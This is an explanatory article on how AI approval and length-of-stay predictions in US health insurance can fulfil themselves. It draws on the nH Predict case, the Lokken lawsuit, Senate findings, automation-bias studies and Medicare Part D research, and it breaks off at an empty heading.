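# Self-fulfilling predictions in AI triage of requests and applications

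## What it means for an approval prediction to confirm itself

An approval model estimates the probability that an institution will approve a request or application. Health insurers apply such models to requests to pay for treatment. Lenders and employers use similar models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan or do well in a job. In each setting, people act on the prediction before anyone knows the outcome, and their actions can help bring that outcome about. A reviewer who sees a low score may look harder for a reason to refuse, and a clinician whose requests keep failing may stop sending them. Developers then train the next version of the model on records of these outcomes. In those records, a prediction that helped cause its own outcome looks the same as one that was simply correct.

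American health insurance is the clearest case, because the model there predicts the insurer's own decision. In utilization review, an insurer checks whether the care a clinician recommends is medically necessary and covered by the policy. Prior authorization is the same check made before the care is given, and payment depends on approval. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes two later checks that AI tools also support, which are whether a patient still needs care already under way and whether to pay a claim once the care is over. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), insurers lack direct access to medical records and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare.

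Triage means sorting requests by score. Those with high scores are approved at once, those in the middle go to a reviewer as usual, and those with low scores are examined closely. Since most requests are approved anyway, an insurer can save much labor by approving the obvious ones automatically. One company said in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report from the association of American state insurance commissioners, that its model was meant to approve a request automatically or pass it to a human for normal review, "and NOT to deny authorizations".

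### Will the insurer approve it, and should it?

Developers train an approval model on past requests, each labeled with its recorded result (such as "approved" or "denied"), to estimate the label from a request's contents. The label records the insurer's decision, even if the insurer should have decided differently under its stated criteria. If earlier reviewers were hurried, or followed a coverage policy that has since changed, the model reproduces their habits along with their good judgment. Mello and colleagues warn that tools built this way treat an insurer's historical denials as "true" signals of appropriateness.

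A model could also be trained to predict something other than past decisions. *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?* (Lenert, Lane and Wehbe, 2023) proposes AI that reflects the judgments of expert panels that include patient representatives. Such a model would come much nearer to estimating a request's merit. It would also cost more to build, because someone has to convene the panels, whereas the insurer already has its past decisions on file.

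In an invented example, an insurer receives 1,000 requests a year for a spinal injection, 500 of type A and 500 of type B. The types differ in something visible in the file, such as which clinic sent it or how the clinic codes a diagnosis. Independent clinicians with the full records would judge 350 requests of each type (70%) appropriate. Past reviewers approved 400 type A requests (80%) and 250 type B requests (50%). So the reviewers approved at least 50 type A requests that the clinicians would have judged inappropriate, and refused at least 100 type B requests that the clinicians would have judged appropriate. Both numbers could be higher, since reviewers can err in both directions within one type.

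The first model uses only the type and predicts 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. These scores are about as accurate as they can be for predicting the insurer's decisions, but as estimates of merit, the score for A is 0.1 too high and the score for B is 0.2 too low. More data of the same kind would not expose the error, because the labels contain no information about the clinicians' 70%.

### From the bank run to the approval score

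The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the idea that a prediction can make itself true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 when a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and the bank fails, although it would have survived for years without the rumor. The bank is fictitious, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, points out, but Merton had in mind the hundreds of real banks that failed this way in the 1930s. He contrasted such predictions with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit.

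For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy had to start out false. He was troubled that the prophet would then cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the beginning, which he called a "reign of error".

Approval models need a slightly wider definition, in which a prediction is self-fulfilling if people acting on it make the predicted result more likely, whether or not it was false at the outset. The score of 0.5 for type B, for example, is not false, since reviewers approved half of those requests. To tell whether a prediction is self-fulfilling, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Suppose the insurer hires new reviewers who would approve 70% of both types without the score. If seeing the score leads them to approve only 60% of type B, it has lowered the approval rate by ten points, toward the predicted 50%, even though the rate is higher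 than it was the year before. Conversely, an approval rate that stays at 50% after the model is introduced doesn't by itself show that the prediction was self-fulfilling, because the old reviewers might have continued to approve 50% without a score.

A self-negating prediction makes the predicted result less likely because people act on it. Merton mentions this only in a footnote, where he calls it a "suicidal prophecy". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give everyday examples of both self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the subject from within machine learning. A video service that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that forecasts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. In utilization review, a low score would be self-negating if it prompted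 the clinic to send fuller records and those records led to approval.

Both are cases of performativity, the influence of a deployed prediction on the data that people later use to judge it or train its successor. Only a deployed prediction can have this influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recall a distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can change events. If an approval model runs in the background and no one reads its scores or sorts by them, its predictions are private in this sense and cannot bring about the outcomes they predict.

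### Around the loop

Once the insurer uses the scores for triage, a single type B request can start the sequence. The request gets a score of 0.5 and goes into the pile for close examination. The reviewer may see the score or may know only which pile the request came from, but either way reads it expecting to find something missing. If the reviewer refuses the request, the patient may appeal, pay, wait or give up. When the next similar patient comes in, the clinician may document the case more thoroughly, ask for a different treatment, or not ask. The insurer's system stores the label "denied" for the first request, but if the clinician doesn't ask next time, it stores nothing about the later patient. Some months afterwards the developers retrain the model, fitting it again on data gathered while the previous version was in use, and the insurer applies the new scores to the next year's requests.

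These links can have opposite effects. A clinician who writes better requests raises the chance of approval, while a reviewer who has grown more suspicious lowers it. These effects can balance at a point where retraining no longer changes the model. Researchers call such a model performatively stable, but its scores can still be a poor measure of the requests' merit.

A prediction can come true along this loop by three different routes, which do different things to the patient and to the records.

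**The decision follows the score.** This can happen without any change by patients or clinicians, because the label is the insurer's own decision and the insurer also has the prediction. Suppose the insurer immediately approves every request that scores 0.8 or more. It now approves all 500 type A requests, and the next model, trained on those records, predicts 1.0 for type A. Human reviewers still handle type B requests and approve half. The gap between the types has grown from 30 points to 50, though no one has read the type A files. The model never denied a request, so using AI only for approvals does not by itself prevent the loop. A lender predicting repayment is in a different position, because granting a loan does not make the borrower repay it.

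**People act in anticipation**, as Merton's depositors did. In medicine this usually takes the form of deterrence, where people hold back requests because they expect refusal or trouble. Deterrence can raise or lower the approval rate, depending on which requests are held back as well as how many. If clinicians hold back 150 type B requests that reviewers would have refused, the insurer approves 250 requests out of 350. The approval rate rises from 50% to 71% and the old score looks far too pessimistic, but no additional patients get an injection. If the clinics with the strongest cases are the first to tire of the paperwork, the rate falls and the score looks accurate.

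In Merton's main example, the decision changes the person. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and most other jobs after the First World War, thousands of Black workers took jobs with employers facing strikes, and the unionists pointed to them as proof. Merton reports that this strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers, which he took as a historical test of the theory. Likewise, a borrower whom a lender turns away may miss the chance to build a sound credit record. A patient who waits months for an injection may deteriorate or recover, so the next request will describe a patient in a different condition.

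This last route is the hardest to detect by checking predictions against merit, because merit has changed. An independent panel might look at the patient a year later and agree with the low score. Lending has a further obstacle called selective labels, meaning that nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### How common the tools are

*The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026, *Health Affairs*) is the main academic survey of the market in such tools. It covers 21 predictive and generative tools, according to the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2026). The researchers worked from what vendors offer online, so their review shows which tools are on sale but not how well they perform. Mello and colleagues say that concrete evidence on use and effectiveness is scarce.

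The most cited adoption figures come from the commissioners' survey, which 16 states sent to large health insurers in October 2024 and 93 companies answered. The Stanford researchers used the survey to report that 37% of insurers used AI for prior authorization, 44% for claims and 56% for utilization management. The survey's own counts suggest that these shares include companies that only planned to start within a year. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memorandum by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025), gives a third set of figures, which excludes companies with no plans to use AI in the area concerned.

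| Area | In use, share of all 93 insurers | In use or planned within a year, share of all 93 | In use, share of insurers with any use or plans in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 19% | 37% | 29% |
| Claims | 33% | 44% | 62% |
| Utilization management | 45% | 56% | 70% |

The left-hand column best describes practice in early 2025, though it overstates the number of approval models. NAIC's definition of AI covered everything from simple regression models to software that reads incoming forms or finds the relevant page in a medical record, and much of this does not predict decisions. Of the 76 companies that sell individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorizations for approval, compared with nine for denial.

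Those answers are almost two years old, and automation has increased since. Becker's Hospital Review's *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%* reports an industry commitment to handle at least 80% of electronic prior authorization approvals in real time from 2027. In January 2026, the federal government began a six-state trial of AI-assisted prior authorization for selected services, including orthopedic pain management, in traditional Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65.

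Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. That figure may hold for the five years together, but it holds for 2022 only if partial approvals count, because the health policy organization KFF reports that insurers fully or partially denied 7.4% of requests that year. For 2024, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives 7.7%, which leaves about 92% approved in full.

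The newest numbers look much worse. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public program for people with low incomes) and 18% in the marketplace plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act.

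Part of the jump in the Medicare Advantage denial rate probably comes from a difference in weighting. The 2025 average weights each insurer by its enrollment, while the 2024 figure counts every request equally, and insurers that require approval more often tend to deny a smaller share of requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth handled 1.0 request per enrollee and denied 12.8%, while Elevance handled 3.0 and denied 4.2%. Two insurers of equal size with those rates would average 8.5% by enrollment but only about 6.4% by request. Weighting may not explain the whole increase, since UnitedHealth's own denial rate for standard requests reached 17% in 2025.

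An overall approval rate depends heavily on what an insurer chooses to review. Reviewing many routine services raises the rate, while exempting the clinicians with the best records, known as gold carding, lowers it because their requests are no longer counted. Traditional Medicare requires permission for only a short list of services and denied 22.9% of requests in 2024. The invented insurer's 65% approval rate for spinal injections is lower than traditional Medicare's overall rate, but the rate for a contested procedure could be well below the average for all care. Outsiders cannot yet check this for Medicare Advantage because the published figures are not broken down by service. The federal agency that runs Medicare began collecting figures by service in a pilot this year and expects to extend the requirement to all plans in 2027.

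## How a score changes the reviewer's decision

A score can change an insurer's decision even when every reviewer tries to judge each request on its contents. The score may determine beforehand whether a person reads the request, on what day and for how long. It may also appear on the reviewer's screen as a recommendation, and managers may measure staff by how closely their decisions match the recommendation.

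### Which requests a person reads, and when

An insurer that approves requests automatically has to choose how high a score must be to skip review, and that choice depends heavily on the price of the care. Let p be the probability that a reviewer would approve the request, S the money the insurer saves if the reviewer refuses it, and R the cost of the review. An insurer that cared only about cost would send the request to a reviewer whenever the expected saving, (1 − p)S, exceeded R, which happens when p is below 1 − R/S.

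Suppose a review costs an insurer $50 and a refusal saves it $500. The insurer would then approve any request scoring above 0.90 without a review. The saving can be much larger for nursing care after a hospital stay. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average nursing-facility stay in traditional Medicare at about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home. At those prices, an insurer that refused the facility and paid for home visits instead would save about $12,700. That raises the threshold to 0.996, so even a request with a 99% chance of approval would go to a reviewer.

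UnitedHealthcare, the insurance business of UnitedHealth Group, considered a model with similar inputs in early 2021. The model sorted requested procedures into those to "auto approve" and those to set aside for the review team. Its inputs included the labor an automatic approval would save, the potential for fraud and waste, and the service's current denial rate. If a high denial rate counted in favor of review, as seems likely, that input created a small feedback loop, because services that reviewers had often refused would keep going to reviewers, and only reviewers could refuse them again.

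Scores can also set the order in which reviewers take the remaining requests. Before treatment, patients lower in the queue wait longer. Once care is under way, the insurer can stop paying only when somebody reviews the case. If a patient's condition stays borderline for two weeks, a score that schedules the review for day 17 makes the stay likely to end that day.

Software can also change how much time a reviewer spends on each file. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved another tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points clinicians to the evidence in a record that is relevant to the request. In tests it cut six to ten minutes from the average review. According to the committee's minutes, the tool was never a valid basis for approving or denying a case, and clinicians had to verify the evidence themselves. But a clinician who reads only the highlighted passages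 can miss relevant evidence elsewhere in the record, even after verifying each passage.

### nH Predict

The best-documented case of managers tying staff targets to a prediction is nH Predict. This tool forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this care for several Medicare Advantage insurers, including UnitedHealthcare and Humana. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in May 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe how the tool was used.

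A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, living situation and physical abilities. The software compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million past patients and returns an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. The case manager then follows the patient's progress and gathers records from the facility. If the case manager doesn't extend coverage, the case goes to a naviHealth physician, who can deny coverage.

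Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, got a forecast of 16.6 days in 2019. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which was a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth physician cited the forecast when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". This happened before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, but it shows that a forecast could become part of a physician's reasoning about coverage.

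Former employees told Ross and Herman that after the purchase, the forecast changed from a guide to a date they had to meet. Internal documents set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast days in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023. Managers measured this in aggregate, so if the tool forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, those patients could stay a total of 101. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and as many as 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

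A training document had instructions for case managers on how to respond when nurses argued that a patient was unsafe to leave. The case managers were to point out that the forecast was based on similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay.

### Why a gap of 1% says little about accuracy

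The target compared total actual days with total forecast days, and the people responsible for meeting it could influence the actual days. A forecast within 1% of the actual stay therefore doesn't by itself show that the prediction was accurate.

Suppose the tool forecasts a ten-day stay for each of ten patients. If they could all recover at their own pace, five would be ready to leave after 8 days and five after 16, for a total of 120 days, 20% over the forecast. Now suppose the insurer stops paying for the slower five after day 12, and they leave.

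| Patients | Days until ready to leave | Forecast days | Actual days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five faster patients | 8 each | 10 each | 8 each |
| Five slower patients | 16 each | 10 each | 12 each |
| All ten together | 120 | 100 | 100 |

The gap between forecast and actual days is now zero. Yet the forecast was two days too long for half the patients and six days too short for the rest, and five people left four days early. The insurer's data would include the two right-hand columns but lack the column needed to detect these errors.

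naviHealth's counting method could hide forecast errors even if no one pressured patients to leave, because a patient who left early offset one who stayed late. In 2023 the total explicitly included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to the hospital or chose to recover at home. A patient who returned to the hospital after three of ten forecast days would have freed seven days for the case manager's other patients.

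When Ross and Herman investigated, naviHealth had published no study of the tool's real-world performance. A fair test would compare the forecasts with the stays of similar patients whose insurers had not acted on the forecasts. Even that test would measure past practice more than medical need. As the physician Ziad Obermeyer told Ross and Herman, "Length of stay is not some biological variable", since it also depends on whether patients have family to help them and money to pay.

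The shorter stays may still have been appropriate. For decades, nursing homes had made money by keeping patients as long as possible, and one former case manager supported the tool because it aimed to get people home sooner, where most want to be and the risk of infection is lower. But a stay could meet the 1% target either because the patient recovered on time or because their coverage ran out.

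### UnitedHealth's account and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth says naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards employees for doing so. It told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not govern any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, the company's name for case managers, who may approve care but not deny it. About 122 physicians make the denials, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators do use the tool to help schedule reviews of a patient's stay, but they are meant to set the dates using their own clinical judgment.

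Much of this is compatible with the former employees' account. A physician may read a file conscientiously and never look at the forecast, even though the forecast has already influenced when the file arrived and what the coordinator recommended. The coordinators had the most direct knowledge of each case because they spoke with patients and facilities, but they also had the length-of-stay target. Medicare's regulator told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

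The dispute is now in federal court in Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The suit began in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare's policy documents promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, so the court has to determine whether the company kept that promise.

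In March 2026, an *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records on how it evaluated and paid the staff who make recommendations about care, but it does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that the plaintiffs won at least part of what they sought in six of seven categories.

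The court has deferred the central factual question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification, and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The plaintiffs also argue, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the clinician review they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits suits over prices filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs object that the company raised this defense too late.

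News coverage often says nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Because this group is small and self-selected, its reversal rate cannot be used as the error rate for all denials, let alone for the forecasts.

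### What the Senate subcommittee found

The lawsuit mainly concerns patients already in a nursing facility. The Senate subcommittee focused on the insurer's earlier decision of whether to authorize post-acute care (care in a nursing facility, rehabilitation hospital or similar place after a hospital stay). UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of its Medicare Advantage members' requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for requests of all kinds rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period, because post-acute care makes up a small part of the total.

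In its order, the Minnesota court notes that the increase followed UnitedHealthcare's adoption of naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is consistent with the forecast contributing to the increase, but several things changed in those years, and UnitedHealth says it used the forecast mainly outside prior authorization. The company says that coordinators have not used it in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, but this does not establish how they used it earlier. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 shows a coordinator completing nH Predict to determine the "optimal" placement for a patient still in the hospital.

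Part of the rise may come from routing rules rather than from a score. Ross and Herman report that until November 2023, naviHealth barred its frontline clinicians from approving rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. The clinicians had to pass these requests to physicians, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth disputed this and said these were complex cases that needed a physician's expertise, but it also said it did not know its own denial rates.

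The subcommittee's most direct evidence of a model's effect on reviewers comes from UnitedHealthcare's test of the automatic approval model. According to committee minutes from April 2021, early testing had sped up case handling and produced "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The minutes attribute the increase to evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. Clinicians still issued the denials, and those using the model denied requests more often. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month, after members raised concerns about the cost of increasing manual reviews. In late 2022, a company working group explored predicting which denials patients would appeal.

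CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model for hospital and other inpatient admissions that it had built to "Maximize Approvals". The company found that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought should be denied. Later documents called these "Mistake" approvals and put their rate ten times higher for post-acute care than for acute hospital admissions. CVS defined a mistake by its own view of what to deny, so an independent clinician might have agreed with the model in some of those cases.

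In another program, CVS proposed concentrating on requests with "a significant probability to be denied". This is a sensible use of reviewers' time if the probability reflects merit, but if it reflects past refusals, theedge closest scrutiny goes to the patients whom reviewers have already been refusing. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable from 2019 to 2022, but the number of these requests it put through prior authorization rose by 57.5%, while its enrollment grew by roughly 40%. In 2022 the company set aside a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

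### Missed evidence, or a push toward refusal?

UnitedHealthcare's explanation of its test results is plausible. Hurried reviewers overlook things, and if a tool finds a note showing that a patient walks safely and has help at home, the clinician has a good reason to deny a nursing facility stay. When federal inspectors re-examined a sample of prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019, they concluded that 13% met Medicare's rules and should have been approved, so by that standard most of the denials were correct. The subcommittee also cites studies, mostly with data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than those in traditional Medicare and did as well or better.

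The test result would also be the same if the tool searched harder for reasons to refuse than for reasons to approve. Suppose reviewers of 1,000 files overlook 30 decisive facts against the requests and 30 decisive facts in their favor. A tool that brings up only the unfavorable facts produces 30 more denials. An auditor will find a real fact behind each of those denials and conclude that the tool works, although it did nothing for the 30 patients whose favorable facts were overlooked. The passages the subcommittee quotes from the minutes mention neither the size of the increase nor any search for missed evidence in patients' favor.

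The test supports only the conclusion that reviewers working with the model refused more requests. Whether their decisions were better depends on the merit of the extra requests they refused. The financial documents give some reason to doubt that they were, at least at CVS, which judged a model partly by the savings it would lose through approvals. The subcommittee calls the denial figures troubling whether they resulted from predictive technology or human discretion.

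### How far people follow scores elsewhere

Hospitals offer a close comparison, because predicting a patient's discharge can hasten it. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo, Pauphilet and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that estimates each morning which patients will leave within 24 or 48 hours. More than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers across seven American hospitals used it. After the hospitals adopted the tool, the average stay was 0.67 days (about 16 hours) shorter. They introduced it gradually and without randomization, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

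A prediction like this can shorten a stay harmlessly, because staff who expect a patient to leave tomorrow can order the medicines and arrange the ride home today. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict similarly, as a way to organize home care and safety equipment in time. A shorter stay looks the same in the data whether someone removed an obstacle to going home or stopped the payment.

Courts provide better-controlled evidence on what happens when an official sees a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge deciding on bail received a risk assessment of the defendant. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. By contrast, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found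 that Virginia's judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, though their use of the scores appeared to fade over time.

A recommendation can affect decisions separately from the risk estimate behind it. In the working paper *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright argues that judges who follow official advice have less to fear if a released defendant commits a crime. An insurance reviewer whose manager tracks departures from a forecast has a similar reason to follow it.

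Scores can also change how much weight people give to risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and government loans. In the loan task, seeing a risk assessment made participants' predictions of risk more accurate, but it also made participants more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

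Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being swayed by a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

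People can resist a bad score when they know something that it leaves out. For a time, a technical fault caused a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show its staff some miscalculated risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff, who had other information about the family, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A physician deciding on a nursing stay from a summary, with little time, is less able to notice that a forecast doesn't fit the patient.

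One approval model outside insurance is GRADE, which the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin developed for its doctoral admissions. It learned from past admissions to predict how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. Waters and Miikkulainen (2014) report in *GRADE* that reviewers saw the predicted score with an explanation of what most influenced it, and spent most of their time on applicants near the borderline. Total reviewing time fell by at least 74%. The department had stopped using the tool by 2020, citing the difficulty of maintaining it.

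Faculty members still made the decisions, but GRADE saved time largely by shortening the review of applicants whose predicted result was clear. A promising applicant with an unusual record might have needed a long reading to overcome a low score. If a reviewer skimmed the file and accepted the low score, the department recorded a rejection that matched the prediction, without learning what a full review would have found.

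## How clinicians change what they request

A clinician who expects a refusal may not make the request, may ask for a different treatment, or may word the same request in a way that is more likely to succeed. These reactions don't all move the approval rate in the same direction.

### Three reactions and the approval rate

In the invented example, reviewers approve 250 of the 500 type B requests for a spinal injection. Suppose half of these requests have a 30% chance of approval and half a 70% chance, and clinicians can tell which are which. If clinicians stop sending the weaker half, reviewers approve 175 of the remaining 250. The approval rate rises from 50% to 70%, but 75 patients miss out on an injection that reviewers would have approved.

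If clinicians instead drop half of their requests at random, the rate stays at 50% and approved injections fall to 125. If they drop the stronger half, the rate falls to 30%.

Asking for a different treatment usually raises the approval rate, because the new request is more likely to be approved than the one it replaces. Suppose clinicians drop 150 of the weaker requests and replace the other 100 with requests for physical therapy, which the insurer approves 90% of the time. The insurer now approves 265 requests, up from 250, although only 175 are for injections. If the alternative needs no approval, the clinician submits no request, and the insurer's records look the same as if the clinician had given up.

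Better writing also tends to raise the approval rate. Suppose 100 of the weaker requests are weak only because the file doesn't show that the patient has already tried physical therapy, and adding a note about it raises each request's chance of approval to 70%.

| What clinicians do | Requests | Approved | Approval rate | Injections approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, as before | 500 | 250 | 50% | 250 |
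| Drop the weaker half | 250 | 175 | 70% | 175 |
| Drop half at random | 250 | 125 | 50% | 125 |
| Drop the stronger half | 250 | 75 | 30% | 75 |
| Drop 150 weak requests, switch 100 to therapy | 350 | 265 | 76% | 175 |
| Drop 150 weak requests, add the missing note to 100 | 350 | 245 | 70% | 245 |

An approval rate of 70% can therefore mean 175 approved injections or 245. The effect of a prediction also looks different for the patient than it does in the records. When a clinician sees a low score and doesn't file a request, the insurer doesn't pay for the injection, just as if it had refused, so for that patient the prediction has fulfilled itself. But the unfiled request is missing from the data, and the remaining requests are approved more often than the old score predicted, so in the records the prediction appears to have negated itself.

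Insurers can also lead clinicians to ask for less by approving only part of a request. Axios' *Why prior authorization woes haven't disappeared* (2026) reports data from Silna, a company that sells AI-powered support to medical providers. In this small sample, large insurers denied fewer than 1% of requests but only partly approved about 15% of those for physical, occupational and speech therapy. A therapist who asks for twelve visits and gets eight may ask for eight next time. The insurer then records a full approval, though the patient gets no more care than before. If a therapist instead asks for eighteen visits in the hope of getting twelve, and gets twelve, the insurer records a partial approval even though the patient gets all the visits the therapist wanted.

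### How much drug use disappears

Economists used random plan assignment in Medicare Part D, where private plans insure prescription drugs, to measure the effects of prior authorization, the requirement that a plan approve a drug before covering it. Members with low incomes pay almost nothing for covered drugs. When their plan closes or becomes too expensive for their subsidy, Medicare randomly assigns many of them to a new plan unless they choose one themselves. One plan may require prior authorization for a drug that another covers without it, so chance largely determines which of these patients need approval.

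In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) compared patients whom Medicare had assigned to plans, drug by drug, within the same region and year, using data up to 2015. About 91% stayed in their assigned plan. Requiring prior authorization reduced the share of people who took a drug at all during the year by 26.9%. The researchers counted step therapy, a rule that patients must try a cheaper drug first, as a form of prior authorization.

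Patients replaced about half of the lost use with another drug in the same therapeutic class, and the rest with no drug in that class. Sicker patients switched more often, replacing 79% of the lost use if they had five or more chronic conditions, compared with 38% if they had none. The restrictions mostly discouraged people from starting a drug and had less effect on those who had taken it the year before.

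The restrictions saved about $96 per person per year, while the forms cost about $10. It is unclear whether patients were worse off, because the estimates of health effects were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a real benefit. The restrictions had smaller effects in drug classes that the researchers expected to be especially beneficial, which suggests some targeting.

### Refused, or never requested?

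Brot and colleagues could see which prescriptions patients filled but not which requests clinicians sent. The 26.9% fall therefore includes both patients whose requests insurers refused and patients whose clinicians never sent one. To estimate the cost of paperwork, the researchers used rejection rates from earlier studies. If N patients get the drug and insurers reject a share r of requests, clinicians must have sent N/(1 − r) requests.

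The same formula gives rough limits on how many people never asked. Of 1,000 patients who would take a drug if it were unrestricted, 731 take it when it needs permission and 269 do not. The first three rows below use rejection rates from the range that Brot and colleagues considered, and the last shows how high the rate would have to be for rejections alone to account for all 269.

| Assumed rejection rate | Requests sent | Refused | Never requested | Share of the fall from not asking |
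|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 731 | 0 | 269 | 100% |
| 4% (the researchers' preferred rate) | 761 | 30 | 239 | 89% |
| 15% (their highest rate) | 860 | 129 | 140 | 52% |
| 26.9% | 1,000 | 269 | 0 | 0% |

On these assumptions, clinicians' decisions not to ask account for at least half of the fall. But Brot and colleagues warn that none of the borrowed rates fits their setting well, because some come from a single area of care and others include hospital services. The formula also ignores repeated requests, and the table assumes that everyone an insurer refused would otherwise have taken the drug. Nobody has measured the 89% directly, and it only illustrates what a 4% rejection rate would imply.

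The absence of a request doesn't always mean that the clinician expected a refusal, either. Brot and colleagues cite a survey by the company CoverMyMeds in which 83% of drug authorization requests began only after the patient had run into the restriction. They suggest that many patients learn at the pharmacy counter that the drug needs authorization and never go back to the doctor. Their doctors may not know that they went without the drug.

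The study does show that a high approval rate is poor evidence that prior authorization has little effect. An insurer could approve 96% of the requests it receives while more than a quarter of the drug's potential users go without it.

### Who gives up

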